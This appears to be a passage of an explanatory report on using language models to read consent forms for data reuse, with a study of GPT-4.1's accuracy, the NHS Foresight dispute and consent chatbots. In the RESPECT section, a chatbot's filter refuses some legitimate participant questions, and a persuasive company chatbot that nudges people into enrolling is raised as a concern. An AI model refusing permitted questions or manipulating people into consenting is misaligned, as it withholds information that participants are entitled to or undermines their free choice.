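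Local consent wording probably affects the model's accuracy at least as much as language does. Amugongo and colleagues suggest that the model may handle some languages or writing systems less well, but that can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also varied among countries whose forms were presumably nearly all in English. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Enhanced GPT-4.1 to Support Clinical Trial Informed Consent Review* (2026), the March preprint of the same study, reports that the model got everything right in seven of nine Irish forms and 18 of 30 American ones, but in only nine of 32 British ones. The model also did much better on Taiwanese forms (eight of 13 fully right) than on Danish ones (three of 23).

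Clustering can help a company decide where to assign its reviewers. It could, for example, have people read the Korean and Japanese forms in full. Leaving any country's forms unchecked would be harder to justify, because seven of the 39 Polish forms still had an error, and a sample of ten Norwegian forms is too small to rule out errors in as many as a quarter of Norwegian forms.

How much the 38.1% matters depends on how the answers are used. If a company stores all 21 as a permanent record of what patients allowed, most of its records will contain a mistake. A single request depends on fewer answers. For example, a university researcher who wants to study the trial disease needs the right answers on independent researchers (89.5% accuracy), the trial disease (92.4%) and other restrictions (71.1%). The chance of getting all three right is at most 71.1%. The same limit applies to every other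 request, because any use of the data may be subject to a restriction elsewhere in the form.

### The restrictions the model missed

The 71.1% on restrictions was the lowest score of the 21, and it still makes the model look better than it was. These are the results for all 488 forms:

| | Model reported a restriction | Model reported none |
|---|---|---|
| Experts found a restriction (108 forms) | 10 | 98 |
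| Experts found none (380 forms) | 43 | 337 |

The model found 9.3% of the restrictions in the consent forms. Its accuracy was 71.1% only because most forms had no restrictions, and a program that always answered "no restriction" would have scored 77.9%. Of the 53 forms the model flagged, ten (19%) contained a restriction, compared with 22% of all the forms. A reviewer would have found about as many restrictions by reading 53 forms chosen at random.

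Failures of this kind allow uses that should have been stopped. Suppose page 9 of the melanoma form allows research on related diseases, but page 13 requires an ethics committee to approve any research outside the trial. If the model's answers include the permission but omit the condition, anyone who relied on them would give the skin cancer researcher the data without the ethics approval that the patients were promised.

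The search step is probably not the main cause of these errors. Five to ten passages of 2,000 tokens each hold very roughly 7,500 to 15,000 English words, enough to cover most or all of a 15-page form. In many cases, then, the retrieved passages must have included the restriction, and the model failed to identify it. In longer forms, the search may have missed the relevant passage.

The wording of the question may partly explain the errors. The version in the preprint asks whether the form contains sentences with the same implied meaning as a few examples. One example requires an ethics committee to approve additional research, another promises confidentiality except where the law requires access, and a third commits the company to following a law cited by number. These examples have little in common, and it is hard to see what general rule the model was supposed to draw from them.

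Accuracy on this question rose from 48.3% on the first batch of validation forms to 83.7% on the last. The model found only ten restrictions in all four batches together, so at least 77 of its 87 right answers in the last batch were on forms with no restriction. The improvement must have come mostly from fewer false alarms, or from the last batch having fewer forms with restrictions.

Amugongo and colleagues reply that restrictive wording is hard for people to spot too. Most of the other questions depend on words such as "medicine" or "disease", while a restriction can take almost any form. This is plausible, but the study did not measure how many restrictions a trained reviewer misses. If the experts overlooked some, the true number is higher than 108, and the model's performance on the rest is unknown. The difficulty is a weak defence of a model that missed nine in ten of the restrictions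 the experts did find, but it would justify having two people read each form for restrictions.

### Uses the form does not mention

Just under half of the model's errors (48.9%) were in cases where the right answer was "not mentioned". On the 16 questions that offer this answer, the model was wrong in 19% of the cases where the form did not mention the use, compared with 6% of those where the form allowed it. The model did much worse on some questions than on others, as these counts of right answers show.

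| Question | Form allows it | Form does not mention it | Form forbids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the sponsor, its affiliates and contractors use the data? | 409 of 418 | 25 of 67 | 3 of 3 |
| May researchers study related medicines? | 295 of 307 | 103 of 177 | 4 of 4 |
| May researchers study any medicine? | 272 of 282 | 88 of 192 | 4 of 14 |
| May independent researchers have the data? | 270 of 314 | 147 of 149 | 20 of 25 |

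When a form did not mention research on other medicines in general, the model was wrong more often than right. Its wrong answers were either yes or no, and Amugongo and colleagues do not report how many were of each kind. A wrong yes is more serious, because it records a permission that patients never gave. A wrong no often changes little, since the company cannot reuse data for a new purpose without relevant wording in the form. In the last row, on independent researchers, the model instead mostly failed to recognise permission that the form did give, which would keep data from people entitled to use them.

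Each time the model made a mistake, it quoted a real passage from the form. The experts found that a few recurring phrases caused repeated mistakes. For example, a form may let the company send blood samples to its partners and contractors without mentioning the data. The right answer to a question about data is then "not mentioned". To catch this kind of error, a reviewer has to check whether the quotation answers the question, not only whether it appears in the form.

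The instructions may have caused some of the mistakes. For the question about related medicines, the instruction was to answer yes if researchers may use the data to "better understand related diseases". Permission to study a disease does not clearly include permission to study other drugs, so a model could follow the instruction and give an answer the experts would mark as wrong.

In the second revision, the team added a safeguard for forms that limit use of the data "strictly" to the purposes described. If the model detects such a limit, a fixed rule changes every "not mentioned" to "no". This is a sensible way to combine a language model with rule-based software, but the rule leaves every "yes" unchanged, so it doesn't correct cases where the model has mistakenly read a permission into the form.

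The label "not mentioned" also covers wording that is ambiguous to the model. A form with no mention of independent researchers gets the same label as one with a confusing paragraph about them, although a person could perhaps resolve the confusion by asking the team that wrote the form. With separate labels, reviewers could see which forms need that follow-up.

Explicit prohibitions were rare in the test. "No" was the right answer in only 205 of the 7,808 cases on recipients and purposes, and the model got 37 of those (18%) wrong. Half of the 16 questions had five or fewer prohibitions, so the model's perfect score on the four about related medicines is weak evidence. The first test of DUOS left a similar doubt because it reported complete agreement but not the number of refusals.

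### How the experts marked the answers

In the validation phase, the experts decided on the right answers while comparing them with the model's. This helped them spot recurring mistakes and improve the instructions, but it also made it easier to accept a debatable answer they would not have reached on their own, which would inflate the model's score. Amugongo and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent, blinded outside experts.

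Part of the improvement from 81.6% to 89.6% may not have come from better instructions. In the preprint, accuracy on whether a form mentions genetic information was 65.1% for the first 438 forms. It was already 98.9% for the first 89 validation forms, before the team had made any of its three revisions. The new forms may have been easier, or the experts may have applied a different standard.

The revisions also mean that the 488 forms were not a single test of a finished tool:

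| Stage | Forms | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 89 | 84.0% |
| After the first revision | 14 | 82.3% |
| After the second | 281 | 90.7% |
| After the third | 104 | 92.1% |

The last 104 forms give the best estimate of the final version's accuracy, but the tool may do worse on forms from other companies because the third revision added example phrases to the instructions, including a fragment from the validation forms. Accuracy on whether researchers may study any medicine also fell, from 79.7% after the second revision to 59.6% after the third. That is one of the broadest permissions a form can give, and a company that checked only the average accuracy across questions would have put the new version into use without noticing the drop.

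All eight authors, including the experts who marked the answers, worked for Boehringer or for Staburo, a company in Munich, so they had an interest in the tool performing well. They did publish the 9.3% and 38.1% figures, though, which a team trying to promote the tool might have left out. A bigger limitation is that the results all came from one company's review process, with its own questions and criteria for a correct answer. A university hospital with older, less standardised forms could get very different results.

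The reported time savings don't include the time a person spends checking the tool's answers. The tool took 1.95 minutes to process each form, compared with 7.06 minutes for a manual review, so a reviewer who spends more than about five minutes checking saves no time. A yes can be quick to check, because the quotation shows where to look. To check an answer of "no restriction", the reviewer has to read the form, which is the job the tool was supposed to take over. The study did not test whether reviewers would correct wrong answers.

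### A chatbot with a higher score

Amugongo and colleagues knew of only one other study of language models reading consent forms for data reuse. In 2024, Liu, Borgman and colleagues presented a chatbot that answers questions about one form at a time, and they reported 96.6% accuracy.

That figure is higher than any average in the Boehringer study, but it rests on two forms. Errors cluster by form, so asking many questions about two forms reveals little about accuracy on a third. Testing GPT-4.1 on two of the Norwegian forms would have given a score of 100%, while testing it on two of the five Italian forms would have given a much lower score, because it made errors on all five. The chatbot also lets users type their own questions, so two reviewers may word the same question differently and get different answers. Boehringer's fixed questions avoid that problem, but any flaw in their wording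 is repeated on every form.

### Language models in ethics review

Several teams have tested whether language models can help ethics boards review consent forms. A board checks whether the form tells patients what they need to know, so the model mostly has to look for information that should be there, which is a different task from answering questions about data reuse.

Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o Japanese-language study documents and asked for the main points. GPT-4o reached 80% agreement on the study's aims and background and 100% on its design, and its answers varied little over ten runs. But a single evaluator judged the answers without a reference set of correct ones, and the documents were mock materials published by Japan's health ministry. Consistency over ten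 runs is also weak evidence of accuracy, because a model can repeat the same misreading each time.

A British test had a stronger design because its two reviewers did not know which model had produced each answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-4o and Microsoft Copilot on six clinical trial applications, using 32 queries about the participant information sheets. Claude was the most accurate and found the most departures from official guidance. The reviewers rated 77.6% of its responses "very good", compared with 56.7% for ChatGPT and 45.2% for Copilot. Some of the queries were clerical, such as whether the sheet explained every abbreviation. A model that answers these well would save an ethics board some tedious work, but abbreviations are easier to check than restrictions because they have a recognisable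 form.

*InformGen* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring how accurately a model reads consent forms. The researchers mainly wanted a model to draft the forms, but they also used GPT-4o to check whether drafts followed rules derived from US regulatory guidance, and compared its judgements with those of human annotators for 100 trials. On the sections about procedures and risks, GPT-4o agreed with the annotators in more than 80% of the cases where they thought a draft met a rule, and in more than 85% of the cases where they thought it did not. Overall, it tended to be stricter than the annotators.

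Those results are much better than 9.3%, even though GPT-4o is an older model than GPT-4.1, probably because the tasks differed. Wang and colleagues gave the model a specific rule, such as that the form must identify which procedures are experimental, and a section of text to compare with it. Boehringer's model had to notice any restriction. This suggests replacing the one open question with several narrow ones, such as whether the form requires an ethics committee's approval for new research, bans transfers abroad, or excludes commercial use. Narrow questions would still miss restrictions that nobody had thought to ask about, but they would probably catch many of the common ones.

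Specialised products do not necessarily perform better than general models. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review*, a January 2026 paper on research oversight, reports that Kwon and colleagues examined 42 AI applications built to help with ethics board submissions. Only four had any training for the purpose, one of them on a single consent form. Only five of the 42 could describe what an ethics board does, which research it reviews and what consent normally requires.

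### Newer models

GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and AI companies have since released much stronger models. There appears to be no published test of how well models released in 2026 extract reuse permissions from consent forms. The Boehringer paper came out in October 2026, but the team submitted it in March and tested only OpenAI's models. It found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 comparable overall. Its figures therefore probably understate what the best current models can do, by an unknown amount.

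Studies of similar tasks give some reason for caution. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, from September 2026, had three models check published clinical trial reports against CONSORT, a standard list of items that such reports should contain. On average, ChatGPT-4o found that the papers met 80.8% of the requirements, Gemini 2.5 Flash 64.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest of the three, 54.7%. The choice of model can therefore change the answer to whether a text contains something, though the scores alone do not show which model was right. If a repository switches models, the new one could interpret old consent forms as allowing more or less than the previous one did.

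Missing information also causes problems in other tasks. In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, published in November 2026, a model judged how far flaws in a study's design might have distorted its results, and it struggled when the text lacked the relevant details. The paper cites similar findings by Saadi and colleagues, who tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Gemini 3 Fast and Claude Opus 4.6 and concluded that the models still needed human oversight. Judging a study's design takes more scientific knowledge than reading a consent form, so these results may not apply to consent forms. Still, they give no reason to assume that newer models no longer read too much into texts that omit information.

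Boehringer could settle much of this cheaply. It already has 488 forms with expert answers, and at GPT-4.1's speed a new model would process them in about 16 hours. Outside reviewers, without knowing which answers came from the model, could then check the forms for every answer on which the model and the experts disagreed and for a sample of those on which they agreed. The first result to check would be how many of the 108 restrictions the new model finds.

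## What can a consent form not settle?

Even a model that read every consent form without error would often have to answer "not mentioned". The study team may not have foreseen the proposed use, the law may have changed since the patients signed, or a patient may want to withdraw consent. Someone then has to decide what to do with the data, because reading the form more accurately would not settle the question.

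### Does "health research" cover training an AI model?

Suppose the patients in our imaginary melanoma study had agreed to any health research. A university lab wants their records to train a general medical model, which would learn from many patients' histories to make predictions about almost any disease. The lab can truthfully code the project as health research, so a matching program would approve it.

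The argument for approval is that training a model is a method, and consent forms rarely restrict methods. Researchers have fitted statistical models to patient records for decades, for example to estimate heart attack risk, without asking patients to approve the method. If every new technique required new consent, broad consent would serve little purpose.

The argument against approval is that the project would produce a general model that other people could use for their own ends, whereas a conventional study usually produces a paper full of averages. An insurer could set prices with the same predictions that a doctor uses to plan treatment. The conditions on the melanoma dataset apply to anyone who receives the dataset, but not automatically to anyone who receives the model. Large models can also memorise pieces of their training data, so publishing the model could expose parts of patients'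 records.

Much therefore depends on who may use the model afterwards. If the lab keeps it in a secure research environment and asks the data access committee before each new use, the training is hard to distinguish from other health research. If the lab plans to publish the model, the patients' consent may cover the training but does not cover publication. The answer is clearer when consent is narrow. Patients who agreed only to melanoma research did not agree to a model that predicts every disease, even if melanoma is one of them.

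Lewis, Clayton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Navigating data sharing in research* that nobody can think through every future use when signing, so researchers should respect what participants would probably expect. On this view, the committee should look beyond the form's wording. This protects patients better than a literal reading, but it is vaguer, and two committees could easily disagree about what the melanoma patients expected. Asking a sample of those patients would give better evidence than either committee's guess.

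Even people who join trials of AI often learn little about the AI from the consent form. *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials* (2026) examined the public consent forms of 114 trials involving AI. In 66 of them (58%), the form did not disclose the type of AI or what it was for, and 21 (18%) mentioned no risks. The public trial registry often had more detail than the form. The versions hospitals used may have differed, and using an AI tool in a trial differs from training one on the trial's data. Still, if forms for AI trials often leave out basic details about the AI, older forms for ordinary studies are unlikely to settle whether patients agreed to let their data be used to train one.

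NIH has settled part of the problem for its own data. In a 2025 notice on generative AI, it warned that models trained on controlled-access genomic data could reveal those data. It told approved users not to share such models outside the approved request or keep them after the project closes. In effect, NIH treats the model as another copy of the dataset. This removes much of the worry about later uses, but it also prevents other researchers from checking or building on the model. A committee still has to decide whether the patients agreed to the training. Pasting the records into a public chatbot is a simpler case, since the data use agreement already forbids it.

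Better AI could help a committee by finding any relevant wording in the consent form and checking whether the lab has explained what will happen to the model. But whether a trained model counts as data or as a research result is a policy choice. A repository should decide this once and publicly, because otherwise the answer will depend on which committee or software tool handles the request.

### Foresight: an AI model trained on 57 million patients' records

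In England, a dispute arose over the purpose of a dataset after someone had trained a model on it. No patient had signed a consent form. During the pandemic, the National Health Service (NHS) collected records from general practitioners (GPs) for Covid-19 purposes only, a limit that worked like a data use limitation at dbGaP. The collection contains the coded GP history of every patient in England who had not opted out, according to *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint by medConfidential, a group that campaigns for the confidentiality of medical records.

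Researchers at two London universities used these and other NHS records to train a model called Foresight. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* compares the model to auto-complete, because it predicts the next event in a patient's medical history from the earlier ones. The training data covered about 57 million people and more than 10 billion events, from November 2018 to December 2023.

#### What had been approved

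The legal basis was a 2020 agreement between the NHS and a group of universities, led by the charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), for research on Covid-19 and heart disease. The health minister Merron (2025) told Parliament in *NHS* that an independent NHS advisory group had reviewed the agreement eight times between 2020 and 2022. A professional group that includes GPs' representatives advised on it twice, most recently in July 2021. Foresight began in 2023, after these reviews.

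Nobody on the NHS advisory groups reviewed Foresight itself. Under the agreement, a project needed approval from the research programme's own board and from the NHS representative on that board. A second answer, Merron's *Medical Records* (2025), lists 71 projects that went through this process and that the groups did not review individually.

The project's supporters can therefore say that the NHS agreed to the process and took part in it. They also stress that the researchers worked with de-identified data and that neither the data nor the model left the NHS's secure research environment. Amazon and Databricks supplied the computing power but had no access to the data or the model. According to King's College London, members of the public helped review and approve the project.

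#### Who objected, and why

A press release in May 2025 made the project widely known. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports that the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) had not known that anyone was training an AI model on GP data collected for Covid-19 research. The RCGP warned that losing patients' trust would undermine progress in AI that could benefit patients.

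medConfidential made a more detailed case. NHS England had publicly described a process in which the professional group reviews any application that includes GP data, and the group's minutes contain no review of Foresight. This is compatible with the minister's account. The researchers may have followed the contract while the NHS failed to do what it had told the public it would do.

The two sides also disagreed about whether this was Covid research. The project's title refers to "patient trajectories across the COVID-19 pandemic", and NHS England's case study lists uses beyond Covid-19 as a future aim. But the researcher Tomlinson told The Independent that the team was already testing whether the model could predict hospitalisation, death and the onset of over 1,000 conditions. One can defend this as a study of the pandemic's indirect effects, since Covid-19 disrupted care for almost every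 illness. But that defence would also cover nearly any medical research on the years after 2020, so the promise to patients would exclude very little.

A third objection concerned privacy. An NHS England spokesperson, quoted by DESIblitz, argued that the data were anonymised and that data protection law therefore did not apply. medConfidential replied that the records kept the dates of medical events. The birth dates of a woman's three children are almost certainly unique to her, and anyone who recognised them could read the rest of her history. medConfidential has the better argument, because under the UK regulator's guidance data are still personal if names have only been replaced with codes.

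#### Where the project stands

NHS England paused Foresight on 29 May 2025 at the request of a joint committee of the two GP bodies. The *AGD minutes* (2025), from NHS England's advisory group on data, record that NHS England's data protection office began a review and that the researchers could not start new projects under the agreement. According to medConfidential, the advisory group did not at first support most of HDR UK's remaining proposals.

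The Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, also investigated Foresight. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* reports that the regulator accepted that Foresight was a Covid project, held NHS England rather than HDR UK responsible for the data, and found that the project had not followed NHS England's rules. The investigation report does not appear to be public, so this summary comes only from a critic of the project.

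In August 2026 the researchers published a preprint. By the time of the pause they had trained several versions of the model and run initial tests, but had not asked to take any results out of the secure environment. medConfidential asks what evidence supported the benefits claimed in the press release. The question is reasonable, but a lack of exported results does not show that the model works badly. According to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), as of late 2026 the project was still paused and the researchers had not submitted it to the advisory group.

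The Covid-only limit has meanwhile changed for another project. In 2026, according to medConfidential's *Why the Biobank breaches matter to you*, the health secretary gave UK Biobank access to the pandemic GP data. The government had presented its plan as covering volunteers who had consented to join a study, which makes it easier to defend than a project using everyone's records. But nobody could have predicted this use from the original terms of the collection.

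In the Foresight case, a program that compared the list of projects with the advisory groups' minutes would have flagged in 2023 that a project using GP data had no recorded professional review. But NHS England and the GPs' representatives would still have had to decide what counted as a Covid-19 purpose. Asking 57 million people individually for consent is hardly practical. A realistic substitute would be to announce the new use, let people opt out before training starts, and have a body independent of the researchers review it.

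### Risks that change after signing

Foresight's critics thought the researchers had gone further than the original permission allowed. eMERGE, a research network in the United States, decided to share less than its consent forms allowed because the law had made some of the data more dangerous to participants.

The network combines genetic data, medical records and questionnaires from ten sites. During the network's fourth phase, the Supreme Court's 2022 *Dobbs* decision ended the constitutional right to abortion, and several states banned gender-affirming care for transgender people. The Department of Justice later demanded identifying patient information from clinics that provided this care. A sensitive code in a patient's medical record could now also help someone bring a legal case against that patient.

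The consent form had warned that researchers might have to disclose participants' identities to comply with the law. It had also promised to protect participants' privacy as far as possible. Lewis and colleagues, who describe the network's response, conclude that no form can define in advance how tightly access to the data will need to be restricted.

Each site proposed codes to leave out, a survey measured how far the sites agreed, and the sites settled the list in a joint discussion. The network stopped extracting codes for elective abortion, gender dysphoria and transition, and suspected child abuse. It also considered leaving out codes for mental health, substance use, medical errors and hormone-related conditions, but kept them. Hormone-related codes, for example, matter for breast and prostate cancer, which are central to the network's research.

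Some exclusions depended on the rest of the record. A hysterectomy can be part of a gender transition, but far more often it treats another condition. The network therefore kept the hysterectomy code only if every entry for sex and gender was female and the record contained no related diagnosis.

The network also made individuals harder to single out. It merged racial and ethnic categories with fewer than ten people and shared only the broadest categories with outsiders. It replaced exact dates with months or years, shared a selection of a patient's visits, and removed or generalised the names of clinics and doctors. These measures limit the research, since researchers can't report separate findings for a small ethnic group that has been merged into a larger category. The code list excludes some inborn hormonal and genital conditions because they could suggest a transition, so researchers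 also lose data on people who have those conditions for other reasons.

AI could help by watching for changes in the law, searching for codes that reveal an abortion indirectly, and flagging entries that seem out of place. Under abortion, for example, the published list includes mechanical problems with a contraceptive coil and, from an older coding system, legal execution. But software cannot determine how much cancer research is worth giving up to make prosecution less likely. The sites made that trade-off with little input from participants, whose earlier feedback had mostly been about the wording of study materials. Lewis and colleagues recommend involving the affected communities in planning future data sharing.

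The network did not need new consent from participants, because it was sharing less than they had agreed to. If it later wanted to restore the abortion codes, the original consent would be a poor basis for doing so, since most participants could not have known when they signed what the risk would become.

The network also loses control of the data when it deposits them. While the project is running, researchers who want to use the data must indicate whether their work could stigmatise anyone, and a steering committee then reviews the request more closely. Once the data are in AnVIL, an NIH committee decides on requests, and the network's advice to it isn't binding. The institution's certificate is therefore the best place for a specific restriction, and the sites have to write it before they hand over the data.

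### What withdrawal can undo

All 114 consent forms in the study of AI trials guaranteed the right to withdraw, but they differed on what would then happen to the data. Thirty (26%) committed the researchers to destroying the data, 29 (25%) allowed continued use of what the researchers had already collected, and only four (3.5%) let the participant choose. The other 51 (45%) gave no information, so even a model that reads them perfectly can only report that the information is missing.

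How much a withdrawal can achieve depends on where the data have gone. If a melanoma patient withdraws five years after signing, the position might look like this:

| Where the patient's data are | What someone can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The study's own database | Delete the record, if the team can still tell which one it is | Old backups |
| A secure research environment | Remove the record from future analyses | Results that researchers have already exported |
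| Copies on other universities' computers | Tell the users to delete the record | Copies that users overlook or keep |
| Published averages | Very little | A tiny contribution to each figure |
| A trained model | Retrain it without the record, or delete it | Any copies of the model already released |

In the first row, destroying the link between names and records protects patients' privacy, but it also means nobody can find the record of someone who wants to withdraw.

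Removing a person's data from a trained model is harder than deleting a row from a table, because training spreads the influence of each record across millions or billions of numbers. The most reliable method is to retrain the model from scratch without the record, but doing this for every withdrawal would be very expensive for a large model. Researchers are developing cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, but it is difficult to verify that they have removed all of a record's influence.

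For most patients, Foresight would behave almost identically with or without their record. The exception is a patient with an unusual history that the model has memorised. medConfidential has argued that Foresight almost certainly contains patient data, and that the researchers had not worked out how to prove that it doesn't. The second claim is better founded, because nobody outside the project seems to have tested the model. While Foresight stays in the secure environment, NHS England can still retrain it, delete it or limit who uses it. Publishing a model mostly removes those options.

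Foresight also showed that the reason for ignoring an opt-out can matter. The researchers left out people who had refused to share their GP records, but a broader national opt-out did not apply. DESIblitz reports that this was because the data were de-identified, while medConfidential attributes it to an exception for pandemic work. If medConfidential is right, the exception holds only as long as Foresight counts as a Covid project, so the dispute about its purpose also affects people who had opted out nationally.

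The law does not remove the problem. *Future-proofing genomic data and consent management* (Oliva, Kaphle and colleagues, 2024) noted that only the European data protection regulation required a right to be forgotten, and that regulation makes an exception for research that erasure would seriously impair.

Good software could make withdrawal more effective by recording every dataset, export and model that used a patient's record, sending deletion requests, and following up with users who do not reply. The study team still has to decide what withdrawal covers, preferably before anyone signs. NHS England's advisory group sensibly suggested that a study of former professional footballers explain in its leaflet when in the analysis it becomes too late to opt out. A study that plans to train a model could likewise give the date when training starts.

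### Participants who were children, have lost capacity or have died

Parents normally consent on behalf of a child, who may live with the consequences for another 70 years. Under US guidance, researchers who are still working with identifiable data should generally ask for the participant's own consent once the participant becomes an adult, unless an ethics board waives the requirement. This rule does not usually apply to de-identified data, because US regulations do not count work on them as research on people. Someone whose parents enrolled them in the melanoma study at 15 could therefore reach 30 without knowing that researchers are still using their genome.

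The harm can occur before the child reaches adulthood. Lewis and colleagues cite the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study, a federally funded US project, where users allegedly obtained children's data and misused them for research on race. A parent who read the consent form carefully might still not have anticipated this.

In Scotland, a government survey asked more than 130,000 schoolchildren about topics including bullying and, for some, their sexual experiences. The form promised pupils that the local authority would not tell anyone their answers, but a different government website said researchers might receive data on individuals. A charity set up by the government later advertised the data to outside researchers. After an outcry, the government and researchers deleted the data, as medConfidential recounts from BBC reports. An AI tool given only the website would have approved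 the sharing. A good tool given both texts would have pointed out the contradiction, and the promise the children had read should have prevailed.

Software can also work out when each participant turns 18 and send a message asking for their own consent. It is harder to decide what to do when someone does not answer. Treating silence as consent keeps the dataset complete but makes the request almost meaningless. If silence counts as refusal, people who never received the message are protected, but the remaining participants may no longer be representative. A reasonable compromise is to continue the uses that the parents clearly agreed to and require the participant's explicit consent for anything new, such as training a general model.

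A similar problem arises when adults lose the capacity to decide, for instance through dementia. Their earlier consent usually still supports the uses it clearly covered, but they cannot agree to new ones. In England, researchers can ask a consultee, often a relative or friend, what the person would probably want. The minutes of NHS England's advisory group describe a study of older patients' medicines in which some participants had consented and others had joined on a consultee's advice. The group learned that the study might need several applications because different opt-outs applied. AI could track which rules apply to each participant. It might also predict what a patient would have chosen, though this would not count as consent.

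When a participant has died, nobody can renew the consent, and the main US research regulations and UK data protection law cover only living people. The footballers' study planned to use dates of death, and its researchers offered to leave out any player whose relatives asked. The advisory group asked how families would find out that the study existed. Such an offer does little for relatives who never hear of it, even if a computer processes requests well.

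Relatives can also have a continuing role in deciding who may use the data. In 1951, doctors took cancer cells from Henrietta Lacks, a Black American patient, without asking her, and laboratories around the world have grown them ever since. The cells' genome reveals something about her descendants. After scientists published it in 2013 without consulting the family, NIH and the family agreed to put the sequence under controlled access in dbGaP, with family representatives in the group that reviews requests.

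## Can AI obtain consent, or give it on a person's behalf?

Researchers could solve many of the problems with old consent forms by asking the participants again, but contacting thousands of people takes staff time, and people get tired of answering. AI could explain studies and answer questions, keep each person's recorded choices up to date, or make the choices itself. If AI makes the choices, it replaces the person's decision, so that role needs a different kind of justification from the others.

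### Explaining a study

Ordinary consent forms could be much better. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) gave 334 American adults one of three versions of a form for a stroke drug trial, all written without AI. The adults imagined themselves as patients, then answered 14 questions from memory.

| Version | Pages | US school grade needed to read it | Average score |
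|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21 | 10.7 | 65.7% |
| Medium | 14 | 6.0 | 79.3% |
| Short | 3 | 5.3 | 69.3% |

The short form was the easiest to read, but its readers did not score significantly higher on understanding than readers of the original. About 95% of all readers felt well informed. Readability scores and readers' own impressions are therefore poor substitutes for testing what people understood.

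Studies of AI-written consent documents often rely on these substitutes. In *Transforming Informed Consent Generation Using Large Language Models*, Shi, Luzuriaga and colleagues had the model Mistral 8x22B write the opening summary of the consent form for four studies. Eight raters, all co-authors of the paper, found the AI summaries about as accurate and complete as the human ones and scored them higher for understandability, 91% against 67%. But the understandability score is based on a checklist of statements a summary should contain, such as that taking part is voluntary, and the team had used the same checklist to refine the model's output. The result shows that a model can follow a checklist that human authors often neglect, but the study did not test whether patients would understand the AI summaries better.

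The review *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a survey in which more than 80% of participants reported better understanding after reading GPT-4's summaries of cancer trial consent forms. This is weak evidence that they understood more, since many of Emanuel's readers felt well informed and still got questions wrong. GPT-4 also made errors when it went beyond what the forms said.

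Some trials have measured understanding directly, mostly for medical treatment. *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies and reports that patients who used an AI tool understood the risks of a procedure better than those who went through consent with a doctor. In another trial, on vasectomy, consultations took 7.7 minutes with AI and 10.6 without. The reviewers had some concerns about bias in all the randomised trials they assessed, partly because patients knew whether they were using AI. The benefit could be smaller for research consent, because people may pay closer attention to their own operation than to a stranger's future use of their data.

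### Chatbots that have to refuse some questions

A consent chatbot needs to answer questions about the study without influencing the decision to join. If a patient asks "Would you take part?", even a well-informed answer could put pressure on them. In *RESPECT*, Giorgi, Ryan and Kim (2026) built a chatbot that tries to recognise such questions, for use in a low-risk study of cognitive training.

The chatbot first filters out questions that it probably cannot answer from the consent form. For the rest, it finds the three most similar entries in a list of 36 prepared questions and answers, and GPT-4o-mini writes a reply from them. The researchers tested it on 100 questions it should refuse and 36 it should answer, and compared it with GPT-4o-mini working directly from the consent form.

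| System | Refused questions it should refuse | Answered questions it should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full chatbot | 97% | 69% |
| Chatbot without the filter | 94% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini with the consent form | 90% | 100% |

The filter caught three more unsuitable questions but blocked about six more legitimate ones. The legitimate questions were rewordings of the 36 already on the list, so the chatbot might refuse more often when real participants ask something new. For a low-risk study, the plain model with the consent form may be better, as long as participants can easily reach staff. In a risky drug trial, the filter could be worth the inconvenience of extra refusals.

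Five research staff members rated the full chatbot's answers, and its average scores by topic ranged from 3.8 to 4.6 out of 5. No prospective participants tried it. Giorgi and colleagues cite an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which language models did well on medical tasks by themselves but did not improve the decisions of members of the public who used them.

Participants also have to open the chatbot. In *Bridging Technology and Pretest Genetic Services*, only 468 of the 1,554 patients offered a chatbot about genetic testing (30%) started a conversation. Of the 391 who finished, 302 chose to read about the basics of genetics and ten chose to read what a positive result means. Some of the others may already have known this, but a chatbot that only explains what patients ask about can easily leave out something important.

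In *Augmenting research consent*, Allen, Schaefer and colleagues (2024) propose conditions that would address this. An ethics board would approve a script with the minimum information every participant must receive, and would later audit a random sample of the chatbot's conversations. Participants could choose a conventional consent process instead, or speak to a researcher as well. The researchers would remain as accountable for the chatbot's mistakes as they are for their own.

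Persuasion is harder to control. A drug company could design a chatbot to nudge people into enrolling, and one scholar cited by Allen and colleagues wants to ban such tools from research consent. Allen and colleagues suggest that a chatbot should be no more and no less persuasive than a human researcher. This aim is sensible but hard to apply, because most conversations between researchers and participants go unrecorded. A chatbot does leave a transcript, so an auditor can check whether it played down a risk or kept pressing someone who hesitated.

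### Letting people change their choices

Dynamic consent gives participants an online account where they can see how researchers are using their data and change what they allow. A patient in our imaginary melanoma study might allow university research on any cancer, exclude drug companies, and ask for a message about any other request. Changes to these settings would apply only to later requests.

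The repository would then need a separate set of limits for each patient. If 1,900 of the 3,000 patients allowed commercial research, a company could receive only those 1,900 records, which might not represent the whole group.

A language model could turn a patient's own words into data-sharing settings, but ordinary wording leaves some cases unclear. For example, "Anything except drug companies" does not settle whether a university lab may use the data in a project that a drug company pays for. The software should ask about such cases, show the patient the resulting setting in plain language, and wait for confirmation. It could also use the repository's records to answer questions such as "Who used my data last year?"

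Oliva and colleagues argue that individuals should control their data, because only they can weigh the benefits of sharing against the exposure of private information. This is a good reason to offer dynamic consent to people who want it, but dynamic consent does little for participants who never log in. It is hard to find reliable figures on how many people keep using these accounts or how quickly they tire of them. Only 30% of patients started the genetics chatbot, which suggests that take-up may be low, although those patients were deciding about a test for themselves.

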